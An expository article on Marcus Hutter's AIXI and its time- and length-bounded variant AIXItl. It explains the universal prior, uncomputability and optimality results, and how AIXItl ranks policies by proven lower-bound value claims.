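# What Hutter's time-bounded and space-bounded optimality results establish, and how they differ from claims of insufficient resources

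## The agent, its environment and four different limits

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed AIXItl, a reduced version that a computer could run in principle. He proved that, by a particular measure, AIXItl does at least as well as every program that keeps within a time bound t and a length bound l. In the abstract of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter calls AIXItl "still effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent".

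The theorem compares AIXItl with a set of rivals. The bounds t and l apply to the rivals, and AIXItl itself may use far more time than any of them. The result is easily confused with the claim that AIXItl does the best it can with the resources it has, which would mean that it beats everything else the same machine could run with the same time and memory. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is mostly a matter of coping with too little time and memory will want to know whether the theorem bears on those limits on the agent itself at all. The answer depends on what the agent is, what "value" means, and what kind of limit is involved.

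### Acting in a known environment

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, such as a camera image or an opponent's chess move, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Then cycle $k+1$ begins. The history is the record of all past actions and percepts, and a policy $p$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history. Hutter intends this framework to cover all AI systems, as well as less intelligent ones.

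The environment can also be a program, $q$, which reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts and rewards. An agent that knows $q$ can find the best policy by adding up the rewards each policy would collect from $q$ between now and a last cycle $m$, the horizon, and choosing the policy with the largest total. Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between zero and some maximum, so there are only finitely many ways to behave up to the horizon and one could check them all. He readily acknowledges that this is unremarkable, because it assumes a completely known world.

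The agent has to add up future rewards because the next reward alone is a poor guide. In chess, a player rewarded only for winning has nothing to aim at for most of the game if it looks one move ahead. Even with a finer reward, such as a count of the pieces on the board, an agent with a one-move horizon would play very badly. An infinite horizon can also fail. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn $k^2$ days of holiday by working $k$ days in a row, so that 10 days of work earn 100 days off. If the agent has a finite life, it works for a while and then takes a very long holiday. If it lives forever, it can always do better by working a little longer first, so it never stops working and never takes a holiday. Hutter therefore keeps the horizon $m$ finite, and concedes that the choice of $m$ is the only significant arbitrary choice in the theory.

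Usually the agent does not know the environment, only the probability that each possible program is the environment. To calculate a policy's expected reward, it discards every program that contradicts the history, weights the total reward the policy would earn under each remaining program by that program's probability, and adds the results. An agent that always follows the policy with the highest expected reward is optimal by construction, provided the probabilities are correct.

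### The universal prior and AIXI's rule

The true probabilities for the world at large are unknown. Hutter deals with this by using the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The theory uses a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. Every environment program of length $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$, which is the chance of spelling out that program with $n$ tosses of a fair coin. This weighting is called the universal prior, written $\xi$. Simple worlds have short programs, so they get large weights, and every computable world gets some weight. Noisy worlds are included because they can be treated as mixtures of deterministic ones.

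AIXI is the agent that puts $\xi$ where the known odds used to be. The value $V$ of a policy is its future reward up to the horizon, weighted by $\xi$, and AIXI always takes the action that begins the policy with the highest value:

$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\; \max_{p\,\in\,P(a)}\; \sum_{q\,\in\,Q_k} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl(r_k^{pq}+\dots+r_m^{pq}\bigr)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the set of environment programs that reproduce the history so far, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $P(a)$ is the set of policies that fit the history and take action $a$ now. The bracket contains the rewards that policy $p$ would collect from environment $q$ in cycles $k$ to $m$. Read from the inside out, the formula totals the rewards in each environment, gives simpler environments more weight, finds the best policy that starts with each action, and selects the action whose policy scores highest.

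As Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI learns by discarding environment programs once they contradict the history. It has no separate learning routine. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of environments that $\xi$ describes.

### A world with two candidates

Suppose that only two environment programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 under either program. Going right gives a reward of 0 under the 3-bit program and 4 under the 5-bit program, so left is better only if the 3-bit program is the true one. The table gives the total reward for each first action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

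| Cycles left | Action now | Total in the 3-bit world | Total in the 5-bit world | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 1 | 4/32 + 1/32 = 5/32 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 4 | 0 + 4/32 = 4/32 |
| 2 | left | 2 | 2 | 8/32 + 2/32 = 10/32 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 8 | 4/32 + 8/32 = 12/32 |

AIXI goes left when one cycle remains but right when two remain, even though the 3-bit world, where going right earns nothing, is four times as likely as the 5-bit world. Going left teaches the agent nothing, since both worlds give the same reward for it. Going right reveals which world it is in. A reward of 0 rules out the 5-bit program, so the agent goes left next time, while a reward of 4 rules out the 3-bit program, so it goes right again. The formula has no term for curiosity, and the agent explores here because, over two cycles, the information is worth more than the reward it risks.

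The weights in the example add up to 5/32, not 1. Dividing by 5/32 would turn them into probabilities (4/5 and 1/5) and the values into expected rewards, which are 1 and 0.8 with one cycle left, and 2 and 2.4 with two. The division doesn't change the ranking, so Hutter leaves it out of the rule.

AIXI is optimal in the same sense as in the table. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No agent could, as Hutter illustrates with two worlds in which the first action leads irrevocably to heaven (reward 1 for ever) or to hell (reward 0 for ever), with the outcomes of the actions swapped between the worlds. Any first action therefore leads to hell in one of them.

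AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward under $\xi$. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which the prior gives some weight. This looks too strong, because the prior depends on which universal computer one fixes at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2015 result of Jan Leike and Hutter about a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent firmly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward for ever. The agent has no reason to test this belief, so it may follow a poor policy indefinitely while still maximising expected reward under $\xi$.

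### Four kinds of limit

People say that AIXI is "impractical" and that AIXItl is "resource-bounded", and both words cover several quite different situations.

A task is uncomputable if no algorithm for it exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. More memory and faster chips would not change this. AIXI is also uncomputable, though showing that takes a proof.

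A computation is infeasible if an algorithm exists but no machine could carry it out. For example, suppose a delivery van must visit sixty towns and return home by the shortest route. Measuring every route is certain to find the answer, but there are about $7 \times 10^{79}$ routes, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hutter uses the same route-planning problem to make this point. This kind of infeasibility belongs to a particular method, and a better method may remove it. Cleverer algorithms can find the best route through sixty towns on an ordinary computer. No better method can solve an uncomputable task, because no algorithm for it exists.

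Writers on AIXI often confuse incomputability with intractability. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* calls AIXI "computationally infeasible" because it sums over infinitely many models, which wrongly suggests that AIXI is a program that would just run very slowly. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu are more exact in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* (2018), where they say that no Turing machine can compute the optimal action in the general case. "Infeasible" is the right word for AIXItl, which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes as needing a finite computer of unphysical size, where AIXI would need an infinite one. In 2012, Hutter called AIXItl "still computationally intractable".

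Resources can also be bounded but sufficient. If the van visits ten towns, there are 181,440 routes, and a laptop can measure all of them in about the time it takes to press a key. Like every physical machine, the laptop has finite memory and speed, but they are more than enough to find the best route.

Once the van is on the road, new orders come in and a bridge is closed. The next junction is twenty seconds away, but the onboard computer would need an hour to work out the best turn. The van has to turn one way or the other before then, so its resources are insufficient. The computer may be the same laptop as before, with the same memory and speed, but the demands on it have grown. Whether resources are insufficient therefore depends on the system's tasks as well as its hardware, and a description of the hardware alone can't establish it. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher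 Pei Wang makes working with insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition of intelligence.

The phrase "time-bounded" applies equally to the laptop with ten towns and the van at the junction. So a time bound in a theorem about agents doesn't by itself mean that the agents are short of time.

### Data and computing time

Hutter designed AIXI to separate how much data an agent needs from how much computation it needs. The theory counts the cycles an agent takes to learn about its environment, but not the computation steps within each cycle.

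Hutter deliberately separated defining the problem from the computing power needed to solve it, and there is a good argument for doing so. He supposes that computing power is unlimited and asks what would still be hard. Perfect chess would be trivial, because the agent could search the whole game, but driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has managed to write down exactly what the problem is. AIXI is his proposal for stating the problem exactly. *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI and its variants, poses the same question of what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue". The split also appears outside Hutter's work. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025), a paper on the theory of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), sorts earlier work by how strictly it limits computation, from results that allow arbitrary computation and address only data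 requirements to results that require end-to-end efficiency.

Encryption shows that a task can require little data but a great deal of computation. In the RSA scheme, anyone may know the public key, which contains the product of two large primes, but reading a message requires the primes themselves. An agent with the public key and an encrypted message has very little left to learn, because the key determines the primes and a short program can find them and decode the message. By AIXI's accounting, decryption is therefore an easy task. A real machine with the same data would have to factor the product, and for large keys no known method on ordinary computers does that in a reasonable time. Hutter grants that computing time matters in the real world, and gives this as his reason for inventing AIXItl.

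## Check whether the optimal strategy can be computed

To choose an action, AIXI needs $Q_k$, the set of environment programs that reproduce the history so far. No algorithm can determine in general which programs belong to $Q_k$, so a machine could never finish this step however long it ran, whereas it could factor any public key given enough time.

The natural way to look for them is to try every program. A computer can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, so that every program eventually gets any amount of running time. It gives each program the agent's past actions and compares the output with the percepts and rewards the agent received. It discards any program whose output differs, and when a program prints the whole history, it adds that program's weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a running total. The total never decreases,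 and it converges to the history's true weight under $\xi$.

The problem is the programs that are still running and have printed only part of the history, or nothing. Some will eventually print the rest and others will run forever without doing so, and Turing's theorem rules out any general method of telling them apart. At any point, the computation therefore gives only a lower bound on the total weight, with no general way to determine how much the running programs will add.

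The missing weight can change what the agent should do. In the earlier example, the agent has a 3-bit and a 5-bit program left and one cycle to go. Left is worth 5/32 and right 4/32, so AIXI goes left. Suppose there is also a 4-bit program that has been running for a year without printing anything. If it eventually prints the history, and rewards the two directions as the 5-bit program does, its weight of 2/32 raises left to 7/32 and right to 12/32, and going left was a mistake. If it never prints the history, going left was correct. Somebody might find a proof either way for this program, but no procedure can decide the question for every program.

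In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) show that no method can calculate the prior, even one that avoids running all the programs. They use the simpler case of predicting a string of bits. If the prior were computable, a short program could print a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior assigns a probability of at most one half. The prior's probability for that sequence would at least halve with each bit and approach zero. This is a contradiction, because the sequence is computable and the universal prior must assign every computable sequence some fixed positive weight.

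### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and mathematicians rank them on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. Level 1, the lowest, contains the computable problems, for which an algorithm gives the right answer and stops.

Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems. An algorithm for one of these keeps making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but in general we can't tell when they have settled. For the halting problem, the algorithm runs the given program and guesses "no" unless the program halts, at which point it switches to "yes". The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but a "no" may still turn out to be wrong. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

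Some questions are harder still, such as whether a program halts on every possible input. There are infinitely many inputs to check, and a failure on any one of them never shows itself. No sequence of guesses is sure to settle on the right answer. A machine could do it only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. Level 3 contains the problems that become limit computable with such an oracle, and level 4 needs a stronger oracle again. (The literature writes the four levels as $\Delta^0_1$ to $\Delta^0_4$.)

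Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, located several versions of AIXI on this scale, and their 2017 paper extended the results. Some versions have a finite lifetime, like the horizon $m$ in Hutter's rule. Others have an infinite horizon and discount future rewards, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. The infinite-horizon agent's value has two definitions, iterative and recursive.

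| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal (within a margin ε of the best value) |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, finite lifetime | at most level 3; at least as hard as halting | level 2; at least as hard as halting |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, iterative value | at most level 4; above level 2 | at most level 3; above level 2 |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive value | at most level 3; at least as hard as halting | level 2; at least as hard as halting |
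| Optimal policy for a known computable environment | at most level 2 | level 1, computable |

The upper limits hold for any universal computer used to define the prior. Leike and Hutter proved the lower limits ("at least as hard as halting" and "above level 2") only for universal computers that they designed for the purpose. For the last row, they assume that the environment never stops and that the discounting is computable.

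In the finite-lifetime row, Leike and Hutter treat the lifetime $m$ as an input and ask how hard it is to compute the optimal policy for any given $m$. They do this because the question is trivial for a single fixed lifetime. The optimal policy is then a finite list of what to do after each possible history, and some program contains that list. In that sense, AIXI with a lifetime of 1,000 cycles is computable.

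### Ties, endings and the infinite horizon

The last row of the table shows the effect of ties on their own. An agent that knows its environment can calculate the value of each action to any number of decimal places. If two values differ, enough decimal places will show which is larger. If they are equal, every decimal place agrees, and the agent can't tell whether the values are tied or differ at a later one. Either action would be equally good, but the agent never learns that it can stop calculating.

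Accepting a margin ε removes this difficulty. The agent calculates each action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate, which is at most ε worse than the best one. Leike and Hutter add that the margin may shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the concession is small.

AIXI has the same trouble with ties, and its estimates are worse. The value of an action is a ratio of two totals that both rise as more programs finish printing the history, so the ratio can move up or down. Hutter's rule leaves out the division, but the totals for two actions can still overtake each other repeatedly. Because the values are only limit computable, detecting a tie may require level 3. Allowing a margin brings the problem back to level 2.

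Allowing a margin of error doesn't bring the optimal strategy down to level 1. For one universal computer, Leike and Hutter show that an agent within 1/9 of the best value would have to solve the halting problem. Their prior gives a weight of 1/2 to a world that behaves normally until it sends the agent a number that stands for a program. From then on, one action earns 1/2 in every cycle. The other earns 1 in every cycle if the program halts, but if it doesn't, the world ends and the agent earns nothing more. Whatever the rest of the prior contributes, the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so an agent with a margin of 1/9 must always choose correctly. This world is easy to program because, after the second action, it just runs the given program and sends no percept until that program halts. The wait counts as a single cycle for the agent, however long it takes.

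An infinite horizon makes the optimal strategy harder to compute only under the iterative definition of value, which Hutter used in his 2005 book on AIXI. Some programs in the universal prior print percepts for a while and then stop, so some of AIXI's possible worlds end. The iterative definition adds up rewards over the histories that reach cycle $m$ and lets $m$ grow without limit. A world that ends after cycle 50 drops out of the calculation once $m$ passes 50, along with the rewards from its first 50 cycles, so only worlds that last forever count. Deciding whether a program prints a percept in every cycle is much like deciding whether it halts on every input.

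The iterative definition also leads to strange behaviour. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the world, while another earns 0.01 and leads to an endless world with no further rewards. Leike and Hutter show that an agent using the iterative definition chooses the 0.01. The recursive definition counts every reward, whether or not the world continues. Because rewards are never negative, extending the horizon can only increase the total, so a machine can approach the infinite-horizon total from below, much as it approaches a finite-horizon one. Leike and Hutter recommend the recursive definition for both reasons.

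In papers from 2007 and 2012, Hutter called AIXI's actions approximable or limit computable. But in the abstract of their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable and so "cannot be approximated using finite computation".

Their theorem is narrower than that sentence. It covers the infinite-horizon agent with the iterative definition, on a specially designed universal computer. For the finite lifetime and for the recursive definition, they prove only that exact AIXI can be at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is itself limit computable, so these bounds don't settle whether exact AIXI is limit computable in those two versions. They also prove that, for every universal computer, there is a limit-computable ε-optimal AIXI with recursive value and an infinite horizon, and another with a finite lifetime. Hutter's earlier description fits these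 ε-optimal agents.

Even when an agent is limit-computable, its guesses don't show when they are good enough to act on. If we could compute in advance how long the guesses take to settle, a machine could run for that long and stop, so the problem would be computable.

### An environment that rewards the other action

AIXI cannot be computed by evaluating its prior, because of the halting problem. A diagonal argument also rules out any program that would find the right actions without evaluating the prior. The simplest form of this argument applies to every computable agent.

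Let $p$ be any computable policy that chooses between two actions. We can construct an environment that runs a copy of $p$ on the history in each cycle to compute $p$'s next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The policy $p$ receives 0 in every cycle, while a policy that always takes the action $p$ would not take receives 1. The environment is computable because $p$ is. Making $p$ more sophisticated doesn't help, because the copy becomes more sophisticated in the same way. AIXItl is computable, so there is an environment like this for it too.

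Leike and Hutter use a variant to show that AIXI is uncomputable. Their environment gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every cycle once the agent has departed from AIXI's choice. Suppose AIXI were computable. Then this environment would be computable too, and $\xi$ would give it some fixed positive weight $w$. AIXI would always receive 0 in it. Because an agent of this kind learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes, AIXI's expected future reward would approach 0 and eventually fall below $w$. But departing once would bring full reward forever in an environment of weight $w$, so it would be worth at least $w$. AIXI maximises value, so it would depart from its own choice, which is a contradiction.

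The argument works for every universal computer, and for finite lifetimes as well as infinite horizons, but it requires exact optimality. An agent that only has to be within ε of optimal can ignore a single environment whose weight is less than ε, so Leike and Hutter had to design a special computer for the ε-optimal case.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, applied the simpler construction to agents that have unlimited time to learn. Let $V^{p}_{q}(k)$ be the discounted reward that policy $p$ collects in environment $q$ from cycle $k$ onwards, and let $V^{*}_{q}(k)$ be the most that any policy could collect from the same point. Here $V$ refers to one actual environment and doesn't involve the prior. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two goes to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if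 the gap goes to zero on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl[V^{*}_{q}(k)-V^{p}_{q}(k)\Bigr]=0 \quad\text{for every environment } q \text{ in the class}$$

The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they become rarer and rarer.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem concerns the class of all deterministic computable environments, with a computable discount function:

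1. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. If the reward in cycle $k$ has the discount weight $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

Part 2 is the diagonal argument. In the environment that contains a copy of $p$, the gap is 1 in every cycle, so its average is also 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit the technique to a 2006 paper by Shane Legg.

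The other two parts would hold for an agent with infinite computing power. For part 1, consider a world in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" there. A second world looks the same to this agent, except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Because the agent has stopped making such runs, it never discovers this reward. Part 3 involves a similar conflict. With that discount function, how far the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it looks ahead, and here each exploration would take up a substantial fraction of its life so far.

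Part 2 leaves two possibilities open. The first is an agent that tosses coins, which Lattimore and Hutter note they haven't ruled out, since an environment can copy the agent's program but can't predict the coin tosses. The second is an agent that is only limit computable. Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows AIXI's policy except when it expects to learn enough from a period of pure exploration. In 2017, Leike and Hutter modified BayesExp into a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that the discount function doesn't make the agent look too far ahead.

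### Optimality depends on the universal computer

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal even in the weak sense, contrary to Hutter's conjecture. As Lattimore and Hutter summarise the proof, AIXI eventually stops exploring. So even with unlimited computing power, an agent that followed AIXI's rule perfectly would fail to meet a standard that some other uncomputable agents meet.

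AIXI achieves the highest value under its own prior $\xi$, but this measure of value depends on the universal computer that defines the prior. For prediction alone, the choice of computer hardly matters, because changing it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

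In one of their examples, the agent has two actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. They design a universal computer that reads $m$ extra bits before each program and swaps "left" and "right" in every cycle whose bit is 1. All strings of $m$ bits carry the same weight, so for every world in which going left is rewarded, there is an equally weighted one in which going right is rewarded. All policies therefore have the same value and are optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

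The dogmatic prior, with its threat of zero reward forever, does more damage. It can keep AIXI following any computable policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The agent could be stuck with a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half. The threat doesn't work if the agent looks only one cycle ahead. If it looks further ahead, the threat requires only a small change to the universal computer. With a threshold of 1/1,000, a program for the ordinary computer needs only ten extra bits to run on the rigged one.

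Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these computers are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that programs translate between the chosen computer and some standard computer with little overhead, but the result would then depend on the choice of standard.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there are computable environments that reward it and punish other policies. Leike concludes in his thesis that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, and that these results seriously challenge Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

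Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but it oddly counts an agent caught in an inescapable trap as optimal from then on, because no available action would be better. Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to try the traps, in case one of them hides a reward. "The optimal strategy" therefore means little until one specifies the criterion for optimality. If the criterion is value under $\xi$, as in Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, one must also fix the universal computer.

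### Limits in principle and in practice

Leike and Hutter prove in their paper on bad priors that computable policies can come as close as one likes to AIXI's value at the start of its life. Their proof uses a program with a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in each possible situation during the first $k$ cycles. After that, the program repeats an arbitrary action. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, everything after cycle 1,000 makes up about 0.004 per cent of the total, so a table covering 1,000 cycles loses almost nothing.

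Such a program exists, but building it is another matter. Even with only two possible percepts per cycle, the table would need about $10^{301}$ entries. Because the optimal strategy is uncomputable, no general procedure could fill in the table correctly for every number of cycles.

The diagonal argument also matters less in practice than it may first seem. The environment that defeats $p$ has to run a copy of $p$ in every cycle, so it must do at least as much computing as the agent. A river or a road network is unlikely to do this, though a competitor who has obtained the agent's source code might do it deliberately. The argument proves that such an environment exists for every computable agent, but it doesn't establish how often the agent will meet one.

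None of this is about a shortage of resources like the van's at the junction. Proving that AIXI is uncomputable doesn't show that AIXI, or any agent derived from it, can cope with being short of time.

A time limit avoids the halting problem, because any computer with enough memory can check whether a program produces an answer within $t$ steps by running it for that long. AIXItl depends on this check.

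## Build the bounded agent step by step

One way to make AIXI computable is to limit each environment program in its prior to $t$ steps per cycle and $l$ bits in length. That leaves finitely many programs, and a machine can run each one up to its time limit to check whether it reproduces the history. Hutter tried this first, then set it aside and built AIXItl, an agent that applies the limits $t$ and $l$ to policies and leaves the environments unlimited.

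### A prior with a time limit

Hutter defines the time-limited prior as a weighted sum over programs $\rho$ that calculate how probable a series of percepts is, given the agent's actions:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:k}\mid a_{1:k}) \;=\; \sum_{\rho:\;\ell(\rho)\,\le\, l,\;\; t(\rho)\,\le\, t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:k}\mid a_{1:k})$$

Here $e_{1:k}$ is the percepts and rewards of cycles 1 to $k$, $a_{1:k}$ is the actions, and $t(\rho)$ is the computing time of $\rho$. $\xi^{tl}$ weights programs within the limits by length, as the universal prior does, and gives all other programs no weight. As $t$ and $l$ go to infinity, $\xi^{tl}$ approaches $\xi$. An agent can replace $\xi$ with $\xi^{tl}$ in AIXI's rule and take the action with the highest expected reward.

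This is reasonable if the true environment, or a good approximation to it, fits within the limits. Hutter thinks many problems qualify, such as predicting an easily calculated sequence, classifying examples, or finding the minimum of a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. A strategic game may not qualify, because the environment includes an opponent whose play is hard to calculate, although one could argue that the opponent's abilities are limited too. The chemistry of biomolecules may not qualify either.

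To choose an action, the agent has to consider every way in which the next cycles could go. Suppose there are $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts (counting the reward as part of the percept) and $h$ cycles left before the horizon. There are then $|A|^h|E|^h$ possible continuations. For each of them the agent needs a probability from about $2^l$ programs, and each program may take $t$ steps. Hutter gives the computing time per cycle, up to a constant factor, as

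$$O\bigl(|A|^{h}\,|E|^{h}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t\bigr)$$

An agent that already knows which program describes its environment has only that program to run. If it finds its action by the same exhaustive search, it needs about $|A|^h|E|^h \cdot t$ steps. Not knowing the environment therefore multiplies the computing time by about $2^l$. Hutter wanted this kind of result, in which a single general agent matches every specialised agent within a fixed multiple of that agent's computing time.

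The weakness is that the specialised agents all plan by brute force. In Hutter's chess example, a brute-force player examines every line of play and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. If each side has about thirty legal moves, one move and one reply give 900 possibilities. Three moves each give about 730 million, and forty moves each give about $10^{118}$. In a reasonable amount of time, such a player sees only a few moves ahead, and Hutter calls it very poor. Even without the factor $2^l$, an agent guaranteed only to beat such players would be useless in practice.

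A strong chess program avoids most of that search by dropping unpromising lines early and evaluating positions without playing them out. Because it isn't a brute-force planner, the result doesn't show that the agent with the time-limited prior could match it using $2^l$ times its computation. The general agent would still have to run the full search.

The time-limited prior works better for pure prediction. An agent that predicts the next bit of a sequence looks one cycle ahead, with two possible actions and two possible percepts, so it has only four continuations to examine. The comparison then includes every predictor of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t/2$ steps, provided it restarts its calculation in each cycle. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, accordingly calls time-limited priors suitable for sequence prediction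 but says they fail for the agent.

Even for prediction, the requirement to start afresh is a serious restriction. A chess program can keep its analysis from the previous move, and a robot can keep its map of the building. Hutter calls programs that reuse earlier work "incremental", and suspects that every practically interesting AI system is incremental.

### From environments to policies

Hutter then stopped trying to make the prior easier to compute and turned to the policies he wanted the agent to match. A policy can choose its actions by any method. If the agent could match every program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle, it would match clever chess programs within those limits as well as brute-force ones.

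The ideal agent would need only $t$ steps per cycle and be at least as intelligent as every other program with that limit. Hutter says that such an agent would achieve the final goal of AI, if AI is possible at all, but he suspects that none exists. He thinks a realistic agent would need $c \cdot t$ steps per cycle for some constant $c$. It would run all programs of at most $l$ bits for $t$ steps each and use the best output, which makes $c$ about $2^l$. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl to use more time than the programs it is compared with.

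Running every candidate program and keeping the best is an old idea in computer science. Hutter compares it to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The method still needs a way to recognise the best program, and Hutter regards his criterion for doing this as the new part of his construction.

Hutter calls the method a "best vote" because a single program determines each action. With the time-limited prior, all the environment programs influence the action through something like a weighted majority, since each contributes to the expected reward in proportion to its weight.

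In the construction, $l$ limits the length of the program's code, not the memory the program uses while it runs. A program of a few hundred bits can fill a great deal of memory, limited only by how much it can write in the $t$ steps allowed per cycle. In the abstracts of both of his 2000 reports on the theory, Hutter describes agents bounded by time $t$ and "space" $l$, which is easy to misread because computer scientists normally use "space" to mean memory. The abstract of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses "length" instead.

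Running many policies side by side creates a problem that AIXI doesn't have. Only one program's action is carried out in each cycle, so the history soon contains actions that the other programs would not have taken. If AIXItl considered only policies that fit the history, as AIXI does, it would discard a program the first time its output differed from the action taken, even if that program would have been the best one later. Hutter therefore gives every program the actual past actions as input, along with the percepts, and each program computes its next action from that history.

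### Programs that estimate their own value

The agent also needs a number by which to rank the programs. It can't use the value $V$ of each policy under the universal prior, which AIXI maximises, because $V$ is uncomputable, like AIXI's own action, and approximating it by brute force takes too long.

Replacing $\xi$ with a computable version doesn't solve the problem. Hutter notes that the approximation is crude if the agent has only about $2^l \cdot t$ steps to calculate it. But he also wants the agent's behaviour to approach AIXI's as the limits are relaxed, so the yardstick must approach the value under $\xi$.

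His solution is to have each program estimate its own value. In each cycle, an extended program outputs an action $a_k$ and a claimed reward $w_k$, which is its estimate of the value of its own policy from now until the horizon. It must produce both within $t$ steps, and the agent follows the program with the highest claimed reward.

Without a further condition this would fail at once. A very short program that always goes left and claims a trillion would win every cycle. Hutter therefore admits only programs that are valid approximations, which means that they never claim more than their true value:

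$$w_k^{p} \;\le\; V_{\xi}^{p}(\text{history}) \qquad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every possible history}$$

The condition only rules out overestimates, so a program may report far less than its true value. A program that always reports 0 is valid whatever it does, because rewards are never negative.

In the earlier example with a 4-bit program still running, policies can base valid claims on the two programs that have already printed the history. With one cycle left, those two programs make going left worth 5/32 and going right worth 4/32, so policies that go left or right can safely claim these amounts. If the 4-bit program eventually prints the history too, the true values are 7/32 and 12/32, and both claims were too low but still valid.

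If a policy goes right and claims 12/32 before the 4-bit program has finished, the claim may be correct, but it is unjustified unless there is some other proof that the 4-bit program will print the history. Lower bounds are easy to find because Hutter does not divide by the total weight, so each new environment program can only add to a policy's value.

When more than one cycle remains, the claim depends on the program's later actions as well as its next one. A program can't claim the value of an excellent plan and then drop the plan in the next cycle, because $V$ is the value of the policy the program actually follows.

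### Proving that a program is valid

Testing cannot establish validity. If a single claim in a single history is below the true value, a machine can eventually confirm this by running environment programs until their weighted rewards add up to more than the claim. If the claim is too high, the total never reaches it, and the machine cannot determine whether the programs still running will make up the difference. The definition also requires valid claims in every cycle and every history, including histories the agent will never encounter.

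A proof can cover all of these cases at once. Hutter fixes a formal system, with axioms and rules of inference, that can express facts about Turing machines and what they compute. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. A proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check a finished one line by line, and the check always ends. As long as the axioms are sound, every program proved to be a valid approximation is one.

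Programs with such proofs exist. Hutter describes a series of them, based on the method that approximates AIXI's value from below. The $i$-th program stops the approximation after $i$ steps, then outputs the best lower bound it has reached as its claim, together with the corresponding action. The core of the validity proof is that a partial sum of non-negative terms can't exceed the full sum. As $i$ increases, the claims get arbitrarily close to the best value any policy can achieve.

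The number of steps required may differ greatly from one cycle or history to another. Hutter points out that this does no harm, because the agent may follow a different program in each cycle. In his earliest account of the construction, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he asserted that such a series exists, but the explicit recipe came later.

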